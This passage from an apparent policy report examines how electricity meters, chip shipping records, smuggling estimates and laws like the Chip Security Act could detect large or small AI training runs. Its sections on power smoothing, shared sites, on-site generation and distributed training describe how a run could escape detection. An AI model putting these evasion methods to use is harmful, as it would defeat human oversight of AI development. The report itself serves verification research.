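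PJM adopted the 50 MW figure in the plan it filed in November and would list such loads on a registry. It would study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. All six grid operators that received FERC's orders have filed proposals, but Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds no single national standard in them. Comment periods were still open in early December.

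The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive set a much lower threshold, requiring data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report figures such as their annual electricity use. These reports identify small sites, but a yearly total can't reveal a two-week run.

The table's last column gives the largest run that H100s could complete in 90 days at each threshold, assuming 40% utilisation and every chip on the same job.

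| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Law, with draft connection standards published | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| FERC's suggestion, adopted in PJM's plan | 50 MW | Proposed | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| US Energy Secretary's advance notice | 20 MW | Early proposal, never a rule | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| EU reporting duty | 500 kW of IT power | Law | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

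These are legal thresholds, not physical limits. Regulators chose the American ones to protect the grid, and a utility can measure a 49 MW site as well as a 50 MW one. A developer with GB300s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on about 44 MW, below both the Texas and FERC thresholds.

### One megawatt among other loads

The cluster that trained DeepSeek-R1 needed about 0.9 MW. EPRI equates a 100 MW data centre with 80,000 homes, so 1 MW is about 800 homes. Seven 150 kW car chargers running at once also draw about 1 MW, and a large hospital can draw more. Any utility would notice a customer the size of the DeepSeek-R1 cluster, but it has many other customers that size.

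How often the meter is read matters for a run this short. R1's reinforcement learning (RL) took less than 12 days. If the cluster's average draw was three quarters of its peak, it used about 190 MWh. A customer drawing a steady 270 kW for a month would use the same amount, so the two would look the same on a monthly bill. Readings every 15 minutes would show a block of high demand nearly two weeks long, if the chips were idle before and after.

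A steady load is also a clue to training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, reports that training looks like a large, fairly constant industrial load over hours and days. Shops and offices use much less electricity at night, but cold stores, bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres also run around the clock. A utility that searched its records for steady 1 MW loads would therefore find many that were not training. The search would work best where the load was unusual for the building, such as at a warehouse whose demand rose from 50 kW to 1 MW in a week.

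### Why thousands of chips rise and fall together

A faster meter can detect a much more distinctive sign of pretraining, which is that the whole cluster's power drops and recovers with each training step. The chips must combine their corrections before any of them can go on. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating, but may draw little more than its idle power while waiting for the others. Every chip starts waiting at nearly the same moment, so their drops in power coincide.

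*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds at these pauses, or about 560 W of its 700 W. If 10,000 H100s do this together, their combined power falls by 5.6 MW. If each chip fluctuated by the same amount but at random times, most of the changes would cancel. The typical combined swing would be only about 56 kW, because it would grow with the square root of the number of chips.

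> Synchronised swing = number of chips × swing per chip
>
> Unsynchronised swing ≈ √(number of chips) × swing per chip

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded the pattern on racks of H100s during a large training job. Most of the fluctuation fell between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second. The paper describes swings of tens of megawatts within a single data centre in extreme cases, the same scale Meta reported from its Llama 3 training.

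Some runs have smaller power swings because developers try to overlap communication with calculation, which shortens the pauses. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training with a drop in power of about 30%. That would still be more than 10 MW at the 55 MW site for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a more complicated pattern, in which training loads follow a slow cycle with a faster ripple at 5 to 30 Hz during its high phase.

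A utility's 15-minute readings don't show any of this, because each one averages hundreds of pulses. An outsider might still notice the largest swings, because they spread through the grid. Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations near 1 Hz. Choukse and colleagues describe a faulty generating unit in Florida that drove an oscillation of about 200 MW in January 2019, until operators took it out of service. A 10 MW swing is a twentieth of that size and would be far harder to trace to one building.

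### Serving users and reinforcement learning

Chips that serve users don't work in sync, because requests arrive at random and answers vary unpredictably in length. Each prompt causes a short burst of heavy work, but these bursts largely average out across thousands of chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* attributes the variation in demand to the requests, not to any schedule the operator sets.

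Power planning provides some evidence of how training and serving differ. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that measured how much more equipment an operator could safely add to the same power supply. The figure was only about 3% for training, because the servers peak together, and about 21% for serving, even though individual servers also had high peaks.

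There seem to be no published power traces of a large RL run, so its power pattern has to be inferred from how the run works. In INTELLECT-3's run, the servers generating responses worked independently, much like servers answering users. Only the 128 chips that updated the model would have had their power use rise and fall together. If each chip's power swung as much as an H100's does when it drops by 80%, the total swing would have been about 70 kW at a site drawing 0.8 MW. Pretraining on all 480 chips could have produced a swing nearly four times as large.

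R1's cluster would have looked different, because DeepSeek used the same chips for each phase in turn. Power probably fell towards the end of each batch, as idle chips waited for the longest attempts to finish, then changed again when the update began. This cycle is slower than pretraining's, and an instrument set to detect roughly one pulse per second could miss it. An observer could therefore mistake RL for serving in one design and for irregular training in the other.

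### Telling workloads apart by their power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the most relevant test for a whole site, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether an inspector with a single meter on a data centre's supply could tell that the operator was training a model while claiming only to serve users. They had no readings from a real site, so they simulated them. In each five-minute recording, one main job, either training or serving, took 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

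The difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link changes the pace for the whole run. The method cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it works out how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical strength across that range. It then looks for the best path through the pieces, one that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about:

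> Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of pieces

Strength is on a logarithmic scale. Training gets a high score because it produces one strong frequency that drifts slowly. Serving produces scattered strong frequencies by chance, but no smooth path connects them, so it scores lower.

With a false alarm rate of 1% on recordings without a main training job, the method detected every simulated training run when the drift was mild and 96% when it was severe. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. That is 1,800 times as often as a meter that reports every 15 minutes. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance.

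A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day for an honest operator, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings over a day and used a stricter threshold, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The main doubt is whether real data centres behave like the simulated ones. For training, the simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model, whose values come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the serving model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Some ordinary work also draws power in a regular pulse, including large batches of requests processed offline and servers that handle only prompts. A chip's power controller can also produce a pulse, which appeared at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, whenever the load varied.

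The method doesn't measure the size of a run either. It would also detect permitted fine-tuning, and an observer would need other information to identify which job caused the pulse. Very small jobs may pulse too weakly to detect. On the single A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip has no others to wait for.

Tests closer to the chip have used real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, took readings at 10 MHz, and separated training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari read the chip's built-in counters once a second and identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though they caught it much less often when someone had disguised it. The counters recorded memory use and other activity as well as power, so an electricity meter couldn't reproduce that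 result.

None of these results comes from the meter of a working data centre. Researchers have few recordings to test on because companies treat them as confidential. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) offers a public set of power traces for fine-tuning and serving, but these are from GPUs, not whole sites. So far, the evidence that a site's meter could reveal pretraining is promising but untested, and there is hardly any evidence that it could reveal RL.

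### Smoothing and batteries

The pulses that would help an inspector are a serious problem for the grid. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings at the natural frequency of a generator's shaft or a long transmission line can also make it vibrate or oscillate more strongly. Utilities may therefore limit how fast and how far a customer's demand can swing, so developers have a strong reason to remove the pulses even if they have nothing to hide.

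One way to keep power draw steady is to give the chips extra work during pauses in computation. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs unneeded multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops, which slowed training by less than 5%. NVIDIA's GB200 has a similar hardware feature that keeps a chip's power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation of a real training job, setting the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

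The hardware function still lets power swing by a fifth of the chip's rating, because the floor can't go above 90% and brief peaks reach at least 110%. On a 100 MW job, that could be a 20 MW swing. If the utility's limit were 10 MW, the operator would have to add something else, such as batteries or capacitors in the racks that charge during pauses and supply power during calculations. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads an 80% drop over tens of seconds.

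*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses in a test on a training cluster spanning a whole region. This is stronger evidence than the simulations that smoothing works at scale, which would make training harder for an inspector to detect. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, equipment that removed half of the pulse made almost no difference to detection, but removing 90% or more near 1 Hz reduced detection to between 45 and 63%.

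A battery that evens out the load has to charge and discharge in time with the training, so an inspector could still record the pulse by moving the meter to the battery, or between the battery and the chips. This is practical when one large battery serves the site or a row of racks. If each rack has its own battery, the inspector needs access to equipment inside the racks, which a utility doesn't normally have.

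Smoothing hardly affects measurements of size. Batteries waste a little energy, and the extra calculations waste more, so the site's average demand stays the same or rises. A utility with 15-minute readings loses no information, because those readings are too far apart to show the pulses.

### On-site generation

Even the size of a data centre can be hard to detect if it generates its own electricity, because the grid meter records only the site's use minus its own generation. A 100 MW data centre with 60 MW of on-site gas generators would look like a 40 MW customer, and one that generated all its own power might have no grid connection.

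EPRI says a significant number of data centres are developing on-site power for some or all of their needs. xAI did this at Colossus to save time, since a developer can often finish a data centre before the utility finishes the power lines. EPRI reported in 2025 that gas generators were supplying power there until the site could draw 300 MW from the grid. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* summarises an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who see the same motive in off-grid projects and expect developers to use the competitive US network of gas pipelines.

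Connection rules are uneven for large sites that share a grid connection with a power plant. FERC's suggested definition of a large load excludes them, and FERC is handling those in PJM separately. Texas has adopted a rule for large users beside existing plants, set out in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*. An observer who checked only one register of large loads could therefore miss a very large site.

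But big generators leave other evidence. At 40% efficiency, 100 MW of gas generation burns roughly 24,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, which the pipeline company meters too. The generators usually need air-pollution permits, and they are easier to see from above than the chips. A 1 MW site burns a hundredth as much gas, and its generator could be mistaken for an ordinary business's backup unit.

### Several workloads behind one meter

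The utility's meter covers the whole building or campus. In a shared building, the utility's customer may be the landlord, in which case the utility knows how much power the landlord buys but not which tenant uses it.

A fast meter might still find a large training job in the mixture. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide the rhythm, some by mixing in other work, and the tracker still detected most of the runs. If two companies trained models in one building, however, the inspector would find two rhythms and need a meter on each company's supply to tell which was whose.

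Slower readings help little here. A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s over 90 days needs 5.5 MW. If a 100 MW campus normally draws between 60 and 80 MW, ordinary changes in demand could be several times as large as the run. If the operator moved chips from serving users to the new run, the campus's total draw might not change.

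## What can chip tracking detect, and down to what quantity?

Chip tracking uses the shipping records of the companies that make and sell AI chips to follow the chips from the factory to the buyer. It can count 16 chips as easily as 16,000, even if they share a building and an electricity meter with other equipment. But most of the records are private, and they become much less reliable after the first sale. The number of chips smuggled into China gives a rough measure of how many the records miss.

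### Why AI chips can be counted

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the American designers' processors, while China's SMIC makes chips for Huawei.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The processor and its memory then go through advanced packaging, which joins them on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, and only a handful of other companies can do it.

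With so few suppliers, an inspector could check one company's records against another's. Each H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a designer that bought 5 million stacks for H100s can't have made more than a million H100s.

Totals like these can't reveal a small number of missing chips, because some chips fail their tests and others sit in warehouses. If a designer ships 5 million chips in a year and 1% are unaccounted for, those 50,000 chips are enough for about fifteen simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP each. To find a few hundred missing chips, an inspector has to track individual chips or servers.

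### From the factory to the data centre

Individual chips can be tracked because each data-centre GPU and each server has its own serial number. A buyer of 512 H100s receives 64 servers, with eight chips in each.

| Step | Records | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| A factory makes the processors | Designer's order, batch numbers | Number of processors started, before any fail |
| A packaging company adds memory and tests the chips | Memory purchases, test results, serial numbers | Number of working chips |
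| A server maker assembles the servers | Parts lists, server serial numbers | Which chips are in which server |
| A seller exports the servers | Invoice, named end user, customs forms, any export licence | Value, destination and often quantity |
| The buyer installs them | Delivery, warranty and support records, inspections | Chips present at a site on a given day |

Governments hold only some of these records, mainly those for exports. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued a rule that added to the records the US government holds. BIS presumes that advanced processors are controlled AI chips if it hasn't approved or authorised their designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome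 that presumption. This should make it harder for an unknown customer to order AI chips in bulk.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

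Resale is harder to follow. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. It argued that this would make chips much easier to track once they leave the United States.

### Smuggling into China as a test

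The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Every smuggled NVIDIA chip was made by a legitimate manufacturer and given a serial number, so the number that reached China unnoticed shows how many chips can be diverted without being detected through existing records.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e (90% interval) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100e.

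Two cases make up about nine tenths of that documented total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly claims that servers worth $510 million reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the Supermicro co-founder charged in the case has pleaded not guilty.

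The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI cites, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, or somewhere that NVIDIA didn't count. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of them were smuggled. Even with an import total and an inventory, the uncertainty covers enough chips for more than thirty 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

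### How the estimate works

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legitimate sales, and can be simplified to:

> Smuggled chips = documented chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

We can do a rough version of this calculation by counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. If journalists and investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

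The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty. In the rough calculation, a rate of 80% lowers the total to 190,000 and a rate of 10% raises it to 1.5 million, a range nearly as wide as the simulation's whole interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the upper end as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

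The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, using press reports and an earlier CNAS model. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, which gives a range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. The median for both years is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

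Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Epoch AI acknowledges that this narrows the interval, because a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the estimates were independent, but five of the documented cases appear in both, and a report of $1 billion in sales may include some of the Supermicro servers. So the real range is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

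Two other estimates provide only limited support for Epoch AI's total, because all three rely on much of the same reporting. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were newer models.

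Investigators may also not detect a shipment until long after the chips arrive. The $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those servers held about 29,000 H100e, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days, so a developer could have finished several runs before the announcement. BIS had put a hold on some shipments well before the indictment, so officials knew something earlier than the public did.

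### What procurement records add

Chinese public bodies publish notices of many of their purchases, and some name the chips. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for a total of $1.7 million (C4ADS, 2026).

These records can reveal lots as small as four chips, which no satellite or electricity meter could pick out in an office building. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a contract for four A100s at a state research institute and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards.

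But the records cover only a tiny part of the market. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated average rate for 2025, about 150,000 chips would have reached China during the six and a half months that C4ADS studied, and the 56 chips are less than 0.04% of that. The comparison is rough, because a university may buy a chip long after it enters the country and private companies don't have to publish their purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

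C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Two of Epoch AI's cases imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the average shipment would have contained about 11 chips, and all 50 together about 540, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning.

In a study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the data company WireScreen analysed a larger set of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases (Costello, 2026, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*). The notices covered A100s and H100s, as well as the A800 and H800 versions that NVIDIA made for China, and they continued to appear after successive rounds of US restrictions. Some described servers containing American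 chips as "domestic" Chinese servers, so a search for NVIDIA's name alone would miss them.

The main findings concern who bought the chips. The 3,800 records can't be converted into a number of chips, because a procurement notice isn't proof of delivery and two notices can refer to the same purchase. The records are better evidence that restricted chips reach particular institutions than of how many reach China.

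### From missing chips to training runs

Epoch AI's interval is about 1.3 million H100e wide. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could support about 400 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP, or four of 10^27. Even 290,000 H100e, the low end of the interval, could complete a 10^27 run in about 100 days if all the chips worked together. Chip records alone therefore can't rule out an unreported run of any size from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

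They also don't show that anyone could carry out such a run. The missing chips belong to many owners, and some are probably serving users or running experiments. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A buyer with 250 H100s would need more than three years to complete 10^25 FLOP.

A 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days would require bringing together 320,000 H100e and connecting them with fast links. That is about two and a half times the estimated capacity of the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images would have a good chance of revealing a site that large during construction. A 10^25 FLOP run in the same time needs only 3,200 H100s, fewer than the number of chips involved in several alleged smuggling cases.

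Scattered ownership is less of an obstacle to post-training. A buyer with 512 chips could repeat R1's reinforcement learning in about 12 days, starting from a model someone else had pretrained. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e equals nearly 1,300 clusters of that size.

These figures come from a market in which sellers wanted customers to find them. A government trying to hide chips covered by an international agreement would probably leave fewer public traces, so Epoch AI's detection rate doesn't directly apply there.

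### Checking where a chip is

Sales records would be more useful if the chips could confirm their own location. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

> Maximum distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be less than 600 km away and can't be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light, so the real limit is nearer 400 km. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. The check also requires proof that the reply came from the right chip, usually a cryptographic signature made with a secret key stored inside the chip.

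NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips, could already do part of this. It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news article, explains that software on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The tool works with the Blackwell and Rubin generations as well as the H100's, but only Blackwell and Rubin have cryptographic proof of the chip's identity.

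On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presented the tool as a way to combat smuggling. NVIDIA also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery but hasn't disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

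Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the world total. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the total was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were GB300s, they would make up only about 1% of that.

The number of chips being tracked also affects how small a loss the system could detect. A smuggled chip might stop replying, but so would one that had broken down or been switched off by its owner. If 1% of 100,000 chips were silent for ordinary reasons, an inspector would have 1,000 to investigate. Five hundred silent chips from one customer would stand out, but 16 could easily be in storage or under repair.

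### The Chip Security Act

US law doesn't yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but the same people said the Act had changed very little.

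The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed in June shows what the requirement might look like. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". It could choose any of the following:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
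- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that gives enough confidence

The requirement has no minimum quantity, so it would cover even a single exported chip. It would not cover chips inside the United States or chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Because it applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, it probably would not cover chips already abroad until they changed hands, though the Commerce Department could separately check where those chips are.

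Huizenga's text lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but doesn't require one. Without that record, the government could make every exporter account for its chips and still have no list of who has 16 or 500 of them. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal background, calls for making the record mandatory. Rehman also points out that inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect them, and that the text allows a year for the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in an earlier draft.

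The bill also became weaker in one way that Rehman doesn't discuss. In the March version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. In the June version, the rule "may include" that requirement, so failed checks might go unreported, in which case they wouldn't help an outside observer.

Companies have disagreed in public about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*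 (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later supports Foster's account, though it doesn't show how well the checks work.

### Lots of 16 and 500 chips

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned s1 on 16 H100s, and DeepSeek used about 500 similar chips for R1's reinforcement learning. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could complete 5 × 10^22 FLOP and 500 could complete 1.5 × 10^24. The table shows whether each record or rule would detect chips in these quantities. The entries for the Chip Security Act follow the June text, and the others are judgements based on the evidence above.

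| Record or rule | 16 H100s | 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for chips made and sold | No | No |
| Serial numbers at the first sale | Yes, in company records | Yes, in company records |
| Chinese public procurement notices | Only if a public buyer names the chips | Only if a public buyer names the chips |
| Press investigations and court cases | Occasionally | Occasionally, often months later |
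| Chip Security Act, new exports | Covered, but a central record is optional | Covered, but a central record is optional |
| Chip Security Act, chips in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |
| BIS rule on rented computing | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

The threshold in the last row is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA gives a similar figure of 750.

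Chip tracking can register a lot as small as a single chip if a company records its serial number and somebody checks it later. Without those later checks, tens of thousands of chips can disappear from the record, as the Megaspeed case shows. An inspector could use serial numbers to identify a missing lot of 16, but only after gaining access to the seller's records and the buyer's building.

### Capacity and use

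Even a perfect register would only show how many chips each owner has. That number limits how much training the owner could do, but it doesn't show whether the owner trained anything. Post-training on chips already in the register adds no new entry.

If DeepSeek ran R1's reinforcement learning on part of the cluster that had pretrained V3, the chip register would have been the same before and after R1. The largest sites have the same problem, since xAI used its Colossus cluster for both pretraining and post-training Grok 4. Checking the chips' locations wouldn't help, because they didn't have to move between stages.

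## What is left to see when a run is spread over several sites or rented inside an existing one?

Satellites, meters and chip registers work best when a training run is the only work in a single building, but many runs share a building or are spread over several sites. Developers often post-train models on chips that also serve users or run experiments, and smaller companies rent chips from cloud providers. Some large companies link several campuses for a single pretraining run, and a few groups have trained models over the ordinary internet.

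### A small job on a large site

A 100 MW site can power about 59,000 H100s. A job on 512 of them, the number of chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning (RL), would occupy 0.9% of the site's chips and draw about 0.9 MW at peak. The 16 H100s that fine-tuned s1 would use about 0.03% of the site's power. If the chips were already serving users before the job began, the site's power draw might not rise even by these small amounts.

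### Who holds a record of the job

The operator knows far more than anyone outside. On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to free servers, and its log normally lists who submitted each job, which servers it used and when it started and finished. A cloud provider also has the customer's account and billing records. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000, enough to be easy to trace in anyone's accounts.

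The cloud provider's bill shows who rented the chips and for how long, but not what the chips did. A company that rents 5,000 chips for a year pays the same whether it uses them to serve users or to train a model. If it rents whole servers and runs its own scheduler, the provider may not have a log of the jobs. A complete account would require records from both companies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres could use such records for "compute accounting". Each site would keep a registry of its chips' activities and show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. This is much easier for large runs than for small ones. In 12 days, 59,000 chips provide 17 million chip-hours, and R1's post-training needed 0.9% of that, so a registry with a 1% error couldn't rule out a run of that size. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would use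 more than 5% of the same chips.

Governments could require cloud providers to pass on some of this information. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US providers identify their foreign customers and report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of large AI models, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a text collected in March 2025. There is no clear evidence that the rule was in force in 2026.

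### Why pretraining needs fast links

Spreading a pretraining run over several sites is harder than renting part of an existing one, because the chips have to exchange so much data. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. Each group computes a correction to the parameters, and all the groups average their corrections before any group starts the next batch.

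Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if DeepSeek-V3's developers had tried this over home internet connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, and each correction takes 32 bits. Every group has to send and receive a full set, so:

> Time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training took about 235,000 of these exchanges, so the run would have lasted roughly 5,000 years. DeepSeek's cluster finished in 54 days, or about 20 seconds per step, including the calculation.

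### Synchronising less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, perhaps 500. It then compares its parameters with the ones it started from. The sites average these differences:

> Shared correction = average over all sites of (parameters at the start − parameters now)

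A second optimiser updates the shared model using the average and the direction of earlier corrections. Every site downloads the result and starts another 500 steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that each copy should ideally be on chips in one place with fast links between them, so DiLoCo removes the need for fast links between sites but not within them.

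*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight groups of chips training this way did as well as fully synchronised ones with 500 times less communication. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would cut exchange time from 5,000 years to about ten. Sending 4 bits for each correction instead of 32 would cut it to a little over a year. That is still much too slow, so a model of that size needs better connections or heavier compression.

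*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early replication using eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model, had slightly less favourable results. In the original experiments, DiLoCo had begun to overtake the stronger comparison run by about 64,000 steps, but in the replication it only drew level at the end, after 88,000. The project also trained a model on machines in three countries at once.

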